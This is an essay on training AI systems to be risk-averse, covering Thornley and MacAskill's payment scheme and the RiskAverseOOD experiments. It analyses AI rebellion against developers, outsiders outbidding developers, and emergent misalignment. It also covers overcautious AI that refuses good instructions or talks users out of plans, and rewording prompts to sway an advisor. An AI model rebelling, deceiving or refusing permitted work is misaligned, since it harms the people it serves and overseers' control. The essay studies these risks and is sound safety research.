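An AI with a CARA utility function and a B of $100 is far cheaper to satisfy. Owning the universe has a utility of practically 1, so the rebellion is worth 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating, and that it gets nothing if they break the promise or if its rebellion fails. It will cooperate if

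0.51 × (1 − e^(−x/100)) > 0.5,

which is true once x passes 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Thornley and MacAskill round this up to $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if s is the chance that the rebellion succeeds and q is the chance that the AI gets paid, the payment has to exceed B × ln[q/(q − s)].

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of being paid | Payment needed if B = $100 | Payment needed if risk-neutral |
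|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | 98% of the universe |
| 50% | 50.01% | $852 | 99.98% of the universe |
| 1 in a billion | 90% | A hundred-thousandth of a cent | A billionth of the universe |
| 95% | 90% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

A risk-neutral AI with a one-in-a-billion chance of a successful rebellion would still rebel unless it expected to receive about a billionth of the universe for cooperating. In this case, a developer has a strong reason to want an AI that turns down gambles with a tiny chance of a huge gain.

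The last row shows where the proposal fails. If an AI is more confident of winning than of being paid, no payment will make it cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this may be true of extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, and those AIs could reveal any bad goals of their own or help with safety research.

The exact value of B matters less here than for the foundation. With a B of $1 million, the AI in the second row would need about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for the labour of a superintelligent system. But an AI can also be too cautious. With a B below about $14, it would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

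### Taking risks with a client's money

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI this cautious could still be a good investment advisor, because its caution covers only its own resources and the right payment scheme can make it risk-neutral about a client's. Hedge funds already do something similar with traders, whose bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money than they would with their own.

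Suppose a client can have $450,000 for certain or an even chance of $1 million or nothing. A risk-neutral advisor recommends the gamble. Suppose also that the AI earns $69 if the client ends up with $1 million and nothing if the client ends up with nothing, which gives the gamble an expected utility of 0.25 for the AI. If the AI's pay is proportional to the client's money, the certain option earns it $31, which has a utility of 0.27, so it recommends the certain option. If the developer pays it only $25 for the certain option, that option has a utility of 0.22 and the AI recommends the gamble. By setting the pay for every possible result in this way, the developer can make the AI's utility proportional to the client's money.

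This works over a limited range, but that range can't be stretched to cover the foundation's long shot. The AI's utility never exceeds 1, so for it to count every life equally up to ten trillion, each life can add at most 10⁻¹³. Saving 2,000 people would then earn the AI about two millionths of a cent. An applicant could also exceed the scheme's range by adding three zeros to the payoff. Nor could anyone pay the AI by results, because it will be a very long time before anyone knows whether the ten trillion survived. A developer could instead pay it for following instructions and for analysis that reviewers judge to be careful. Its attitude to its own income would then have much less influence on which grant it recommends.

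### When the AI also cares about welfare

A risk-averse AI that only maximizes welfare might refuse good instructions because they slightly increase the risk of catastrophe, but Thornley and MacAskill argue that paying the AI reduces this problem. If it still receives its pay after a catastrophe, it can spend the money on making things slightly less bad, which a CARA agent values almost as much as preventing the catastrophe. The AI therefore acts roughly as if it wanted to minimize the chance of a catastrophe after which it can't use its pay to improve things. If q is its chance of being able to spend its pay after a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to about 1/(1 − q), which is 2 if q is 50 percent, 10 if q is 90 percent and 1,000 if q is 99.9 percent.

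A tiny increase can multiply a very small risk by a thousand. Suppose a health ministry asks the AI to carry out a plan that will save 2,000 people but raise the chance of a disaster that kills everyone alive from 1 in a trillion to 1 in a billion. The added risk amounts to about eight expected deaths. The AI would still refuse unless it was more than 99.9 percent sure it could spend its pay after the disaster.

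The ministry would at least notice a refusal. If it had only asked for advice, the AI could talk it out of the plan by describing the danger at length and the benefits briefly. An advisor with this attitude to its own pay therefore needs a separate standard for the welfare of others. Thornley and MacAskill recommend that rules, laws and instructions constrain any concern for welfare that a risk-averse AI has. Developers already seem to be taking a similar approach. In a March 2026 account of its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI treated benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. An AI that mainly cares about following instructions within limits would regard badly breaking them as a catastrophe, so obeying is usually the cautious choice.

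### Whether the attitude would last

Thornley and MacAskill doubt that a sophisticated AI would change its preferences, even if it noticed that it prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of everything and concluded that its training had given it foolish preferences. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so the usual money pumps don't work against an AI that has it. Such an AI would also stay cautious if it considered that many copies of it might face the same gamble.

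This is a good reply to anyone who expects the AI to find an inconsistency in its preferences. But the AI could move from a B of $100 to a B of $1 million without violating any of the axioms, perhaps simply because it had come to want something that costs more. The argument is even weaker for an attitude to other people's lives. An advisor that rejects ten billion independent long shots, when together they would almost certainly save more people, has a moral reason to reconsider even if its preferences are coherent.

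One objection to the payments is that an AI could save its wages and spend them on a rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill answer that 10 cents a day adds very little to the power of a system that may already run companies and advise governments. They compare the developer to a dictator who regularly gives his generals expensive wine, which hardly helps them stage a coup but may make them less inclined to. Another objection is that outsiders could try to outbid the developer. But if the AI thinks they are 50 percent likely to keep their word, it will turn down their offer of the whole universe for a 51 percent chance of $394 from its developer.

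That answer depends on the AI trusting its developer more than it trusts strangers. Developers and users often make AIs offers that aren't real, which Thornley and MacAskill admit could lead AIs to doubt the real ones. They suggest paying AIs real money in training as well as in deployment, and keeping some channels of communication free of false offers. Because the money is real, developers can afford only small gambles in training, so the caution AIs learn there has to carry over to far larger gambles.

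### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Zhang and colleagues built RiskAverseOOD to measure whether risk attitudes learned from small gambles carry over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on imaginary gambles with prizes of at most $100 and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The models' outputs had included the valid objection that a sum like $2.6 × 10⁷⁷ makes no sense in an economy the size of ours, so the prompts included instructions to treat 10⁷⁰ dollars, for example, as 10⁶⁰ times whatever $10 billion can buy today.

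Several methods raised the model's rate of safe choices in the astronomical gambles from its original 2 percent:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers that make the cautious choice. It then took the safe option about 70 percent of the time. Another method, which they call tie training, did equally well.
- Direct preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and makes the model more likely to give the better one. This reached 52 percent.
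- Activation steering leaves the model's weights alone. While the model is answering, the researchers add a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity to push it towards caution. This reached 39 percent.

The researchers also trained a reward model, which scores other models' answers and so could guide further training. It ranked suitably cautious reasoning above both risk-neutral and overcautious reasoning 99.6 percent of the time, though recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. The main effects also appeared in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from Google and Meta. The training didn't significantly lower scores on a general knowledge test.

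A rise from 2 to 70 percent is a large effect for training that never used a prize above $100. But the best models still took the risky option in almost a third of the situations, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe. One successful rebellion would defeat the purpose. An AI with ten opportunities to rebel, and an independent 30 percent chance of taking each, would pass up all ten only about 3 percent of the time. In practice the lapses are probably not independent. A model may fail every time in one kind of situation and never in another, which would be easier to fix if developers could identify the situations where it fails.

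An advisor this inconsistent would also be easy to manipulate. If three wordings of the same question each had an independent 30 percent chance of producing a recommendation for the long shot, a trustee who tried all three would get that recommendation at least once about two thirds of the time.

It is also unclear what the models learned. The safe option usually offers the likelier prize, so a model that always took the likelier prize would often agree with the CARA function. The two rules give different answers in the small-danger version. A CARA agent would give up the health programme to remove the danger, because the possible loss is enormous. A model that goes for the likelier good result would keep the programme open, because the disaster almost certainly won't happen.

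### Caution that spreads

The models' caution also partly carried over to computing time, lives saved and a user's money. Zhang and colleagues can count this as a success, because it suggests that the models learned something more general than a habit about dollars, but it could be a serious fault in an advisor. Someone with a B of $100 prefers a certain $70 to an even chance of $1 million. It may be fine for an AI to treat its own pay this way, but a financial advisor that treated a client's savings this way would be useless. An advisor that preferred saving 70 people for certain to an even chance of saving a million would be much worse.

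So the training that makes an AI safe may undo the separation between its own resources and everyone else's. Thornley and MacAskill rely on that separation to keep the AI useful. A payment scheme might restore it, but only for an AI that responds to payment. Developers could also add examples in which the model is cautious with its own money and risk-neutral with a client's, then test it on goods that did not appear in the training examples.

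Other side effects would be harder to anticipate. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training models to write insecure code also made them deceive people and give malicious advice, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, and later training selects whichever best fits the new examples. Thornley and MacAskill therefore consider what sort of character would turn down good gambles, and suggest one who is unambitious, timid, easily satisfied or full of regret when bets go wrong. An easily satisfied AI might be safer, but a timid advisor could harm its clients in ways that a test of general knowledge wouldn't detect, such as recommending too much insurance or burying a clear answer in warnings. Thornley and MacAskill propose experiments to find out which character emerges. If it is a bad one, developers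 could add text about sensible, cautious characters to the initial training text.

Attitudes to risk seem easy to instil. In another experiment that Thornley and MacAskill cite, training GPT-4o once on each of 32 examples made it choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as cautious. So a few dozen careless examples in a training set might also shift a model's attitude without anyone intending it.

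### What to train an advisor to do

Expected value is the simplest training target for an advisor that handles long shots, because a developer can generate millions of gambles and check every answer by arithmetic. Such an advisor would take unlikely industrial and medical dangers seriously, and on Tarsney's permissive view a rational agent may rank any finite list of prospects by expected value. But a model rewarded for following whatever numbers appear in the prompt also learns to obey whoever supplies them. The model might also start maximizing expected value with its own resources, which would make a rebellion with a one-in-a-billion chance of success look attractive. Zhang and colleagues trained on the model's own money and tested other goods, so their results don't show whether an attitude to risk also spreads from other goods to the model's own money.

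A model trained to reject long shots would resist muggers and agree with most people about the small-chance version. The main danger is that it will also dismiss real risks. Suppose every training example offers a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous gain, and the right answer is always the safe bet. Bounded utility and tail discounting both fit those examples, but so does a habit of ignoring any probability written with many zeros. A model with that habit would ignore the chemical company's 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak that kills 20,000 people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths a year across 500 plants.

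Adding examples of larger risks only partly helps. If the model learns to ignore chances of 1 in a billion and to count chances of 1 in 100, its boundary could fall anywhere in the seven orders of magnitude between them. Jet engine failures and many other risks that professionals plan for are in that range. The developer therefore has to add examples throughout the range and decide the right answer for each, which means choosing a threshold after all.

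A developer could instead train the model to respond to evidence, using examples in which the same probability of 1 in 10⁹ comes either from test data or from an applicant's unsupported claim. The model would learn to use the estimate in the first case and question it in the second. It might just learn to trust technical language, though, so the tests should include fluent engineering reports with invented data.

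A permissive advisor would explain what each grant depends on and leave the choice to the trustees. This fits OpenAI's current guidance about helping users reflect without deciding for them. This behavior is harder to reward because no single recommendation is correct. A grader can check whether the advisor gives the probability, says that the long shot will almost certainly save nobody, and asks how the trustees feel about that. But a model can learn to recite those points in every reply, even when one option is better whatever the trustees' attitude to risk or when the promised payoff is plainly made up. Its training therefore also needs cases that call for a firm answer. Even a permissive advisor needs its own attitude to risk for when it has nobody to ask, such as when a foundation lets it award small grants overnight.
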